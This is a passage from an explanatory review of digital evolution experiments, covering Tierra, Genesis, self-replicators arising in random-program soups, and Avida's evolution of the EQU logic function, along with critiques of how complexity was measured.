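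Ray found an even more elaborate example after a run of 15 billion instructions. This program copied three instructions per loop and had evolved a way to double its share of processor time. He called it an increase in complexity because its 36 instructions held a more complex algorithm than the ancestor's 80. That description fits the loop, but the whole program could have at most 36 essential parts, while a later count found 62 in the ancestor.

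### Longer genomes without more information

If genomes were short only because of how Tierra allocates processor time, complexity might rise once length no longer mattered. Ray's longest runs tested this with p = 1. Programs stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then lengthened to roughly 400 to 800 within another one or two million. They did not grow much longer. Populations then alternated between long stable periods and chaotic ones, when sometimes no program produced offspring even of its own length.

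Longer genomes were also more fragile. Ray reports that two populations died out soon after their most common genome length rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He had not lowered the mutation rate as the genomes grew. At the usual rates of copying error, a new 80-instruction program has less than a one in ten chance of a flipped bit, while a 1,400-instruction program has about one flipped bit on average.

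To find out whether the longer genomes were also more complex, Russell Standish measured what the programs' code actually did. His formula, which is closely related to physical complexity, is

C = L − log₃₂ N

where N is the number of different genomes of length L that would behave in the same way. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all, N = 32²⁰ and C = 80 − 20 = 60.

It is hard to decide when two Tierran programs behave in the same way, because what a program does depends on its neighbours. In *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, Standish ran programs against each other in pairs and recorded whether each one reproduced, what its offspring were, how long it took and how often it used the other's markers. He counted two programs as equivalent if they gave identical results against every opponent. One day's run produced 1,660 programs, and the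 half he analysed reduced to 103 distinct types. He chose Tierra because he thought Avida's task rewards heavily weight the result in favour of gaining information.

Standish's fuller study, *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, covers a run of 6 billion instructions with p = 1. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but complexity did not rise. He sorted the programs into 26 representative types, and the ancestor had the highest complexity score, about 70. The nine types that first appeared after 2 billion instructions all scored between 26 and 44. One of them was 397 instructions long and scored 34, so more than 90% of its length added nothing to what it did.

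The fall partly reflects how much there was to trim in Ray's ancestor. It used four-instruction markers where three could do, so evolution could make it more efficient by removing information, a kind of change that Adami's argument leaves out. A run that began with a leaner ancestor might have shown a flat line.

There are other reasons for caution. Standish measured only one run, and he concedes that real complexity may take much longer to build up in the idle code. He tested programs only in pairs, although the social forms involve three at a time, and he estimated N mostly from genomes within two mutations of the original. Even that took nearly eight years of processor time across many machines, while a simple count of the instructions that could not change gave similar results in about three hours.

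Taylor reports that each run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral ones. He points out that a program's success in Tierra depends on how quickly it can copy itself. Tierra's language restricts how programs can interact, and the rest of the environment is uniform memory, so once copying is nearly as fast as the language allows, selection has little else to act on. A richer environment may change this outcome. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes agents that evolved to gather resources over long distances without explicit goals or reward signals, and attributes much of this to rich senses and large, stable environments.

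### Genesis: taking a fitness score away

Tierra never had a fitness score, whereas Anushka Sharma built Genesis to find out what happens when a system starts with one and then loses it. Sharma reported the results in two short papers in July 2026. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) describes a grid of 128 by 128 cells on which two simulated chemicals spread and react. Each of the grid's 512 agents senses its own energy and the chemicals around it, and its genome determines whether it moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing.

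The first version included a fitness signal based on how quickly an agent acquired energy. In the second, Sharma reduced the weight of this signal to zero over 2,000 generations and ran the system for 10,000 generations in all. Seven of 12 runs (58%) remained active, meaning that at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted for more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is wide, from 30% to 83%.

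Activity did not lead to sustained growth in complexity. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) measured phenotype complexity by how poorly the agents' behaviour could be compressed, and in every successful run it levelled off between 140 and 155. Noise could also have raised this measure, as it can any compression measure. Sharma treats sustained growth on it as the test for open-ended evolution and says that no experiment has yet passed.

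She regards the plateau as a structural ceiling. Another possible cause is Genesis's penalty on long genomes, which is 0.005 × L^1.5 plus some further terms, where L is genome length. Making a genome four times as long multiplies the first term by eight, and the system rejects any offspring whose total penalty exceeds a limit. Neither paper reports a run without this penalty.

### Is Genesis really "without fitness"?

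Genesis has no single fitness score once the signal is gone, but it still compares agents by standards that Sharma chose. In *Genesis*, Sharma selects survivors by Pareto dominance on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. An agent with scores of 3, 5 and 2 dominates one with 3, 4 and 2, but not one with 1, 6 and 2, which does better on the second measure.

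Engineers use the same rule to optimize designs for several goals at once. Sharma argues in defence that the system has no scalar reward, a single number to maximize. But an explicit objective can have three parts, and these three help decide which agents survive. One of them, resource acquisition, is very close to the energy signal the experiment was supposed to remove. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* does not mention Pareto dominance and describes only fixed limits that offspring must meet, so it is hard to know exactly how selection worked in the 12 runs.

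Genesis also keeps an archive of genomes that behave differently from the rest. It prunes lineages that become too dominant, and when novelty falls below a threshold it puts archived genomes back into the population. This resembles novelty search, a method that selects for unusual behaviour. Another mechanism tightens or loosens the constraints to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable. When Sharma removed either the archive or this regulator, the failure rate rose from 42% to more than 90%. Continued evolution therefore depended heavily on mechanisms the designer had built in. The archive may also have inflated the measure of activity, because a genetic change can last 500 generations if the system keeps reintroducing it.

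### Organisms that alter their surroundings

Living things often change their environment in ways that affect later selection, as beavers do when they build dams. Biologists call this niche construction, and Sharma tested whether it could end the plateau. In the third version of Genesis, agents could use 0.05 units of energy to release a lasting chemical. In ten runs, the chemical entered the environment. In ten sham runs, agents used the same amount of energy but the system released nothing, so any difference in results had to come from the chemical rather than the energy use.

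After 50,000 generations per run, phenotype complexity had not grown in either group, and a second measure, the complexity of the agents' actions, was 0.068 in both. The chemical had built up as intended in the real runs, but the agents behaved as if it were not there.

The sham control is the best feature of the Genesis experiments, since few studies of this kind separate the effect of an action from the effect of the resources it uses. But the result may simply be due to what the agents could sense. Sharma's list of their inputs includes the two original chemicals and the agent's energy, but not the new chemical. If the third version kept that list, its agents could not respond to the new chemical directly, and the experiment is weak evidence about niche construction in general.

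The two papers also differ on what was measured, and neither explains why. One gives the growth in phenotype complexity as 0.000, which would fit a population whose complexity stayed constant. The other gives phenotype complexity itself as 0.00, although the same measure was 140 to 155 in the previous version.

### Growth in the later versions

For the fourth version, Sharma replaced the genome's string of codes with a small network that generates the agent's controller settings. Mutations can add nodes to this network. She also divided the population into species, so that agents with new structures compete mainly with similar agents and have time to improve. Sharma says this protects new structures from "fitter incumbents", although it is odd that a system without fitness would need such protection.

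Real and sham runs now diverged in genome size and number of species. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* bases this on four random seeds and 5,000 generations, while *Genesis* mentions two seeds and 500 generations and calls the evidence insufficient. Neither paper gives the size of the differences.

The fifth version, in which environments evolve alongside the agents, produced the most striking growth, from about 52 network nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. However, all four follow-up tests used a single seed. In one of them, the evolved agents behaved more variably than agents with the original 52 nodes and used energy more efficiently (1.21 against 1.02). Sharma found these differences significant over 100 episodes, so they are unlikely to be noise between episodes, but the test cannot show whether a second evolutionary run would produce the same kind of agent.

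To test whether the environments had become different from one another, Sharma also ranked the performance of the small and large networks across 30 environments and found a correlation of 0.43 between the rankings, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. For 30 independent pairs, a correlation of that size gives a p-value of about 0.02. The reported p-value would require roughly 600 pairs, and Sharma does not say where they came from.

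It is also unclear how much of the large network was useful. In another run that capped networks at 52 nodes, behaviour stopped becoming more varied after 1,200 generations, and the number of species fell to three, compared with 12 in the uncapped run. This suggests that some growth was necessary. But when Sharma gradually removed connections from the 467-node network, performance held steady until 80% of them were gone and collapsed at 90%. She concludes that function was spread across the network and that the extra structure was not bloat. However, the result also means that a fifth of the connections were enough to maintain performance.

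Sharma raised the question of bloat herself in a forum post, *If this is just bloat why do the sham controls stay flat?*, which asks for the cleanest experiment that would settle it. The sham controls count against the simplest form of bloat, in which networks grow merely because mutations add nodes, since that growth should appear in the controls too. They don't show how many of the added nodes are needed. Disabling nodes one at a time in networks from several independent runs would give a direct count.

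## Does complexity appear in a soup of random programs?

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, and most Avida experiments also start from a hand-written ancestor, so neither system shows how self-copying might begin. Andrew Pargellis obtained replicators from random code in the 1990s, but they came from lucky starting code or lucky mutations. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the stronger claim that random programs which run and overwrite one another tend to produce replicators, with no fitness function and even with no mutation, and that increasingly complex dynamics follow.

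### How the soup works

The soup consists of 131,072 tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. The tapes are programs in BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck, and also the data those programs operate on. BFF uses two heads that point to positions on the tape. Four of its ten instructions move the heads, two increase or decrease the byte at the first head by one, two copy a byte from one head to the other, and two mark the beginning and end of a loop. A loop ends if the first head is on a zero when the program reaches the loop's closing instruction. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random tape contains 64 × 10/256 = 2.5 of them on average.

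In each epoch, the system pairs tapes at random, joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes and runs it from the first byte for up to 8,192 steps. It then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup. Since the joined tape can rewrite itself as it runs, either half may come back changed. If S is a replicator and F is any other tape, the result is

S + F → S + S

By default, random mutation also changes about 2,000 of the soup's 8.4 million bytes each epoch. The number of tapes never changes, so a replicator can spread only by overwriting other tapes. Selection is implicit, and it has little to act on until a program copies itself.

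### How one replicator took over

To find where replicators come from, the researchers gave every byte a label recording when and where it originated. Copying a byte also copied its label. In a run without a takeover, the number of different labels fell gradually from 8.4 million to about 3 million, at which point new labels from mutations balanced losses from accidental copying. When a replicator spread, the number collapsed, because most of the soup then descended from a few original bytes.

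In the run the researchers traced most closely, the first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355, after an interaction that copied bytes from one tape to another. It could not tolerate zeros, probably because a zero in the wrong place ended its copying loop. A period they call "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of replicators took over.

Another replicator from their runs copied itself with a loop containing only three instructions, which move the write head left, copy a byte and move the read head right. Both heads start at the first byte, so the write head's first move wraps around to the far end of the joined tape, and the program writes its copy backwards. The copy still works because the program is a palindrome. The program's second half never runs, but when reversed it becomes the working first half of the offspring.

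### Chance, mutation and self-modification

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To check whether they had been present from the start, the researchers ran another 1,000 random soups for 128 epochs and saw three takeovers. Some replicators could have died out before spreading, since a replicator that is second in its pair may be destroyed by its partner's code. The researchers estimated these losses by adding one hand-written replicator to each random soup, and it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. At that rate, three takeovers suggest that about 14 of the 1,000 soups had a replicator early on, far fewer than the 400 takeovers in the longer runs.

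Mutation was not necessary either. Takeovers were about as common without it, although higher mutation rates made them happen sooner. When the researchers removed mutation and also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, about half the runs had a takeover. Nothing random entered those soups after the start, so the programs must have produced the replicators by modifying themselves and each other.

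Replicators also arose when the researchers put 32,400 tapes on a grid and let each one interact only with tapes up to two cells away. The replicators spread in a wave, which took longer than in a well-mixed soup but gave different replicators more chance to coexist.

### Why some languages produce no replicators

Changing the programming language made a large difference. In one version of Forth, a language that stores values on a stack, a single byte can copy itself to the neighbouring tape. This one-byte replicator became the basis for replicators that copied whole tapes, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also arose in the machine code of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080.

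Self-replicators did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared there either after billions of executions. When they put a hand-written replicator into either soup, it often took over quickly. Replicators can therefore survive in these languages, but they do not seem to arise from random programs.

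Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think length is critical but probably not the only factor. The chance of drawing one particular string of 25 random bytes is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, though other strings may also work. The team also found that the SUBLEQ soups stayed almost completely random, with nothing to change how common each string was.

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that a system can perform any computation yet be unable to support nontrivial self-replication. In their example, computing "heads" move along a row of cells that update by a fixed local rule. A head halts if it meets another head or enters a cell that another has marked. Each head can therefore compute alone but cannot pass information to another, which a program must do to write a copy of itself into new space.

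### What high-order entropy detects

The 2024 experiments identified takeovers by a rise in high-order entropy, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues introduced as a measure of complexity. For a string of n bytes,

high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, which depends only on how often each value occurs. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole string, which the researchers estimated by compressing the soup. The difference between them is the information that comes from relations between bytes, such as repetition.

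The table applies the formula to five soups of 131,072 tapes, assuming a perfect compressor. All values are in bits per byte.

| Soup | H | K/n | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only zeros | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| A replicator with 64 distinct bytes, copied to every tape | 6 | about 0 | about 6 |
| The same 64 bytes in an order that does not work, copied to every tape | 6 | about 0 | about 6 |
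| 1,024 random strings, with 128 copies of each | about 8 | about 0.2 | about 7.8 |

With 64 equally common values, H is log₂ 64 = 6. The compressor stores the string only once, so K/n is close to zero. The measure therefore rises sharply when a replicator fills the soup with copies of itself, and the researchers counted a takeover once the measure reached 1.

High-order entropy detects mass copying well, but it does not measure functional complexity. It cannot distinguish a working replicator from a broken one if the soup contains equally many copies of each, and it does not depend on how many of a replicator's bytes are needed. The last soup in the table contains only duplicated noise, yet it scores higher than the soup full of replicators because its bytes take more different values.

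In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use it to track "structural complexification" in a later soup, and write that "larger values suggest more complex replicators". As the table shows, that inference is unsafe, because a replicator could raise its score by filling idle positions with more varied bytes without changing how it works.

### What happened after takeover?

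Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their evidence for further complexity as anecdotal. In the Forth soup on a grid, one replicator filled the space, but many steps later several variants were competing. The Z80 soup, also on a grid, changed more. Its early replicators copied themselves by pushing bytes onto the stack, and several kinds coexisted in what the researchers call a "sort of symbiotic" ecosystem. Replicators that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory usually replaced them.

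This was clearly evolution, but the later replicators were not necessarily more complex. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added mathematical tasks to a Z80 soup. They found that the stack-based replicators needed their entire 32-byte tape, while the ones that replaced them needed only a few bytes and survived mutations better. The stack-based replicators were also replaced in soups without tasks, though more slowly. The change improved copying while reducing the number of parts copying required, much as selection for fast copying did in Tierra.

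Some Forth replicators did become longer when the researchers replaced the separate tapes with one continuous tape of 65,536 bytes, but the extra length added no new ability. These replicators typically had a long idle section followed by a short working one, which in one example had seven instructions. The researchers think the idle section helped because execution began at random places on the tape, and starting in the middle of the working code usually caused an error. But longer replicators also made fewer copies.

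None of these experiments measured how the number of instructions a replicator needed changed over time. The tape size also limits that number, since a 64-byte program can have at most 64 essential bytes.

### Is the soup better than random search?

In July 2026, members of the same Google team reconsidered the explanation for how replicators arise. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues developed a test that detects a replicator without waiting for it to take over. The test pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, and then pairs the offspring with new random bytes, for five generations. It repeats this in nine separate lines of descent and counts the bytes that are the same in at least three of them. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes pass. Because five is odd, the test also detects replicators that reverse themselves in each generation.

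The soup produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million tested programs. Drawing new programs with all 256 byte values equally likely took 29 million. Three other distributions made some bytes more likely than others. The first matched how often the soup wrote each byte shortly before a takeover. The second gave each byte a 50% chance of being an instruction. The third also favoured the value 64, because in this version of BFF it can start the two heads exactly one tape apart.

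Before a takeover, an interaction in the soup changes about 1% to 2% of the bytes, far fewer than drawing a whole new program each time. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested random walks, in which each byte of a program had a small chance of mutating at every step. The table gives the average number of programs, in millions, tested before the first replicator appeared. The average for the soup was 5 million.

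| How bytes were chosen | New programs each time | Walk changing 2% of bytes | Walk changing 1% of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 | 200 | 440 |
| Frequencies written by the soup | 1.7 | 10 | 19 |
| Half instructions | 0.45 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Half instructions or the value 64 | 0.094 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The best distribution needed 94,000 new programs, about 53 times fewer than the soup. (Knierim and colleagues put the advantage at roughly 25 times, which is right only if each interaction in the soup counts as one tested program. Elsewhere they count it as two.) Even when only 1% of bytes changed per step, both distributions in which half the bytes were instructions beat the soup.

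An earlier argument about Avida helps explain why byte frequencies matter so much. In *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* (2014), Christoph Adami calculated that the chance of finding a sequence with I instructions' worth of information is D⁻ᴵ, where D is the number of possible instructions. Drawing instructions at frequencies close to those in working replicators reduces the information that must arise by chance. In his example, a 100-instruction sequence contained 15 instructions' worth of information. Reducing the randomness per site from 1 to 0.9 lowered the amount that had to arise by chance by 100 × 0.1 = 10, to 5. With 26 possible instructions, that would make success 26¹⁰ times as likely.

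The comparison between the soup and the tuned distributions is somewhat unfair, because the researchers tuned the distributions knowing which bytes were instructions and which value would align the heads, whereas the soup began with all values equally likely. They don't report running a soup that started from a tuned distribution. Such a run would show whether interaction helps when both methods have the same advantage. The results still undermine the idea that interaction is an especially powerful way to search for programs.

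### Does copying build larger programs from smaller ones?

Interaction might still matter if replicators arose by combining small fragments into larger ones. Knierim and colleagues tested this by tracking "mergers", in which the system copies neighbouring bytes together for the first time. A merger can include fragments from earlier mergers, so its history forms a tree. They limited either the depth of this tree or the number of different parent strings that could contribute to a merger. If an interaction exceeded the limit, they left both tapes unchanged.

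Limits as low as two slowed the discovery of replicators only somewhat, but they prevented takeovers. This may be because a replicator's own copying can count as a merger, so the limit can stop a replicator from spreading even if it didn't stop it from forming. Replicators still appeared when the researchers forbade all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by addition and subtraction. They took much longer to appear, and after 50 million epochs they had emerged in 40% of runs.

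Much of the 2024 claim still holds. Replicators do arise without a fitness function, and in the runs without mutation the programs' own activity must have created them. Blind mutation with equally likely bytes is also much slower at producing them, needing 40 to 88 times as many programs as the soup when 1% to 2% of bytes change per step. Replicators still need interaction to take over, because a program that never affects others cannot spread. But the suggestion that interaction is an unusually good way to discover replicators no longer holds up, nor does the suggestion that discovery depends on building up larger and larger fragments. Knierim and colleagues no longer consider interaction an effective model of how organisms recombine genes.

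### Can replicators found at random evolve further?

A replicator could arise by chance and never evolve into anything more complex. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) investigated this in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* by generating a billion random Avida programs at each of three lengths. They found 6 replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30. None of the replicators with 15 or 30 instructions copied itself exactly, even with mutation turned off. Many were "proto-replicators", whose faulty copies eventually gave rise to accurate replicators.

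When the researchers selected only for copying speed, most of the 170 replicators more than doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations. About 3% did not, and the researchers called these evolutionarily sterile. They then placed the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long in an environment that rewarded nine logic functions. Each evolved at least one function in at least one of its ten populations. A hand-written ancestor of the same length did so in only one of its ten, so starting from random replicators was no disadvantage. But the environment rewarded these functions, and the experiment is not evidence that they would have evolved without rewards.

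Selection for copying can make new functions less likely to evolve later. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, studied 75 random replicators whose genomes had to remain 15 instructions long. All but one fell into two classes, named "hc" and "fg" after pairs of instructions in their genomes. The hc-replicators became better at copying quickly, while the fg-replicators were more likely to evolve new functions.

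The difference came from how the two types of replicator copied themselves. If a copying loop has L instructions and V of them copy, copying a genome of 15 instructions requires executing about 15 × L/V instructions. Adding a second copy instruction to a four-instruction loop that has one reduces this from 60 to about 38. The hc-replicators could easily add copy instructions, but each one used up a position that might otherwise have become part of a logic function. The loops of fg-replicators were harder to extend, so more of their code remained free to change.

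Of the 62 hc-replicators, 26 evolved a rewarded function in at least one population. That number fell to seven when populations were selected for copying speed alone for 1,000 generations before the functions were rewarded. The results for the fg-replicators changed little. A period of selection for replication alone can therefore fill a fixed-length genome with improvements to copying and leave little room for anything else.

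In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, about one in 230 million. No program of seven instructions could replicate. They then evolved each of the 914 separately, allowing genomes to grow and rewarding logic functions. Only the fg-replicators evolved any of these functions, and they also grew longer genomes.

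The researchers then put all 914 replicators into the same world and repeated the competition 200 times. In 131 cases, the final population descended from one of the three programs with the highest fitness at the start. All three were fg-replicators, so the fastest early copiers happened to belong to the class that could evolve more functions. C G and colleagues point out that the winner of the first competition could instead limit how complex its descendants can become.

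## Do complex functions evolve only if simpler ones are rewarded?

The random replicators in Avida evolved logic functions in worlds where the researchers rewarded those functions. In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami had tested how much such rewards matter. They wanted to know whether a complex function could evolve by building on simpler ones, as Darwin proposed for organs such as the eye. They rewarded one complex function, EQU, in every population and varied the rewards for simpler functions.

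### How a program earns extra energy

An Avida program runs on a simulated processor with three registers, each holding a string of 32 bits, and two stacks for more strings. The instruction IO outputs the string in a register and replaces it with a new input. Each executed instruction uses one unit of energy. Every program gets a basic supply of energy and can multiply it by outputting the correct result of a logic function applied to its inputs. All 32 bits must be correct, and each function is rewarded only once in a program's life.

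Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operation. It compares two strings and writes 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. A program has to build every other function out of nands. EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree, takes at least five. With the short strings X = 1100 and Y = 1010, the steps are:

1. X nand Y = 0111
2. Y nand 0111 = 1101
3. X nand 0111 = 1011
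4. 1101 nand 1011 = 0110, which marks where X and Y differ (the function XOR)
5. 0110 nand 0110 = 1001, which marks where they agree (EQU)

The program must also keep each intermediate result in the right place until it is needed, which takes further instructions.

Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions, all the logic operations on one or two inputs except the trivial one that repeats its input. Performing a function that needs at least n nands multiplies a program's energy by 2ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the length of the shortest known hand-written program for each function, from a list on the blog The Austringer.

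| Function | Writes 1 where | Fewest nands | Multiplier | Shortest known program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
| XOR | they differ | 4 | 16 | 15 |
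| EQU | they agree | 5 | 32 | 19 |

The multipliers combine. For a program that performs the eight simpler functions, the total is

2^(1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4) = 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million.

Adding EQU raises the multiplier to 2²⁵, so a program that performs all nine functions reproduces about 33.6 million times as fast as one that copies equally efficiently but performs none.

No single mutation could give the 50-instruction ancestor even the simplest of these functions.

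### Taking the rewards away

When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations within about 16,000 generations. They then withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. There are 8 ways to leave out one and 28 ways to leave out two, so they tested 36 arrangements, with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), and at least once under every arrangement.

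The drop in the success rate from 46% to 34% was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), but the comparison is imprecise because one group had only 50 populations. Removing the rewards may have made no difference, or it may have cut the success rate by around two-fifths. Ten populations per arrangement are also too few to tell which functions mattered most.

None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, although the reward was as large as before. A program that performed EQU would have reproduced 32 times as fast as its neighbours and probably taken over, so probably no such program arose. These populations produced more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter.

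Even with no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. The result shows that EQU is far less likely to evolve when simpler functions aren't rewarded, but it doesn't show that EQU can't evolve under those conditions.

Simple functions can arise without a reward, but mutation tends to destroy them. *An Avida-ED digital evolution curriculum for undergraduate biology* reports a class exercise in which students ran populations with and without a reward for NOT. With the reward, NOT generally became more common and was more likely to persist, though not in every student's trial. Selection that preserves a simple function also preserves its code, which later mutations can adapt for other functions.

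### One lineage, step by step

*Supplementary Information for Nature article* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) lists every genotype between the ancestor and the first program to perform EQU in one of the 23 successful populations. The lineage took 111 steps, counting only generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 were neutral.

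Step 3 brought the first sizeable gain, raising fitness by 36% by adding a second copy instruction to the copying loop, which made copying faster. NAND appeared at step 17 and doubled fitness. At step 20 the lineage exchanged NAND for OR_N, which is rewarded twice as much, and two steps later it regained NAND. It made several similar exchanges, such as AND for NOR at step 56. By step 109 it performed every simpler function except XOR, for a combined multiplier of 2¹⁶.

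The mutation at step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and halved its fitness. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype. The next mutation replaced an IO instruction with one that copies a register onto a stack, and the new program could perform EQU but no longer AND. Gaining EQU multiplied fitness by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so fitness rose eightfold. When the researchers reversed the step 110 mutation in the new program, it could no longer perform EQU, which showed that the harmful mutation was needed for the gain and had not merely been carried along.

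The new program needed 35 instructions to perform EQU, and 22 of them were also necessary for simpler functions. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, 26 of them before any program in the lineage performed EQU.

This lineage never performed XOR before it evolved EQU, although XOR looks like the natural last step. XOR is the fourth line of the calculation above, and deleting four instructions from the 19-instruction EQU program leaves one that performs XOR.

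### Why EQU needed its own reward

Lenski's team also examined the mutation that enabled a program to perform EQU in each of the 23 successful populations. In 20 of the 23 cases, the mutation would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. Most of these mutations broke at least one simpler function, and 13 made copying less efficient. In the lineage described above, step 111 destroyed AND, so without a reward for EQU it would have cut fitness to a quarter of the parent's.

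In most of these populations, selection would have acted against the first program to perform EQU if EQU itself had not been rewarded, so rewards for simple functions alone would not have been enough to make it persist. In the other three, the mutation that produced EQU would still have been beneficial, so EQU could have spread as a side effect.

The researchers did not run any populations that were rewarded for the eight simpler functions but not for EQU. Such runs would be a better test, because the 23 mutations came from populations where the reward for EQU could compensate for heavy damage elsewhere. Without that reward, the rarer mutations that produced EQU with little damage might have made up a larger share of the survivors.

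*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, a later Avida study, shows what happens to EQU when it already exists but isn't rewarded. The populations started from a program that could perform OR, AND and EQU. All 100 populations lost EQU when only OR was rewarded, and the same happened when only AND was rewarded. When the researchers instead rewarded EQU and penalized AND, only 47 of 100 populations lost AND. The rest probably kept it because the two functions shared code, so many of the mutations that removed AND would also have damaged EQU.

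### Did the designers build the ladder?

The best-known objection to the experiment comes from supporters of intelligent design, who hold that some features of living things require a designer. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks call the graded rewards "stair steps" that give the search information about its target, and report that Avida performs worse without them. The Mind Matters article *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* (2019) concludes that the experiment merely moves the design from the organism to its environment.

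Both sides agree that EQU did not evolve when simpler functions were not rewarded. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that building on simpler, useful functions is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. This is a good answer, because their hypothesis was that complex functions evolve from simpler useful ones, and testing it required comparing populations in which simpler functions were useful with populations in which they were not.

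They also pointed out that no particular step was necessary. Just before EQU appeared, the parent programs performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven, and each function was missing from at least one parent. The lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), the 23 populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, none of them the hand-written one. The designers chose which outputs to reward, but not the code that produced them. They also did not pick the simpler functions to lead to EQU, since they rewarded nearly all one- and two-input operations.

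However, even when two simpler functions went unrewarded, six others were still rewarded. The study did not test environments that rewarded only one to five simpler functions, and every successful parent performed at least four. The results therefore show that populations can do without rewards for any one or two of the simpler functions, but not how few rewarded functions would be enough.

Winston Ewert raised another objection in a 2014 critique, which The Panda's Thumb quotes at length in a rebuttal. He argued that the real question is whether natural environments contain suitable steps, and that Avida assumes they do. The Panda's Thumb replies that the real world is full of fitness gradients. That is true, but it does not show that a gradient leads to any particular complex organ.

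In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) also regard this as the crucial issue, though they take for granted that complex organs evolve by natural selection. Predicting whether a complex feature will evolve requires knowing which variants mutation can produce and how fit each one is. Avida's designers set the reward for each function, so the experiment can't show how often a usable series of steps exists in nature, or that complexity arises without chosen rewards. Later Avida experiments with parasites address whether other organisms can supply some of the steps.

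Ewert also claims that Avida's parts are too simple to rule out chance, because each is just one of 26 instructions. The populations in which only EQU was rewarded test this fairly directly. Together they produced over a billion genotypes, none of which performed EQU. Chance did not assemble the whole function, though it could supply a missing instruction once most of the others were in place.

### Why genomes had room to grow

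Another of Avida's rules doesn't reward any logic function but helped EQU evolve. It makes a program's basic energy supply proportional to the length of its genome, which offsets the extra energy needed to copy a longer one.

This rule removed the pressure that made programs shrink in Tierra. If every program had received the same basic supply, losing 25 of the ancestor's 35 idle instructions would have roughly doubled its rate of reproduction. That is as large as the gain from performing NOT or NAND, and a population could have achieved it through deletions alone. Early populations would probably have lost much of the spare code that later mutations turned into logic functions.

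*Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) notes that these functions require many mutations and a genome long enough to hold the instructions. The first EQU programs in Lenski's 23 successful populations were between 49 and 356 instructions long, and genomes had strongly tended to lengthen before EQU appeared. Once a program performed several functions, its multipliers would have outweighed almost any disadvantage of a longer genome, so the rule probably mattered most at the beginning. Lenski's team used the rule in every environment, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 46% success rate depended on it.

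### Does every step have to pay?

Selection for simpler functions did not require every mutation to be an improvement. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation in the step just before it that was harmful when it appeared. Barton and Zuidema argue that Avida's high mutation rate makes such pairs more likely than they would be in most real organisms. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a proportion s. It lasts for about 1/s generations, during which a second mutation, arising at rate μ₂, can turn it into an advantage. The pair then arises at a rate of about

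μ₁ × μ₂ / s

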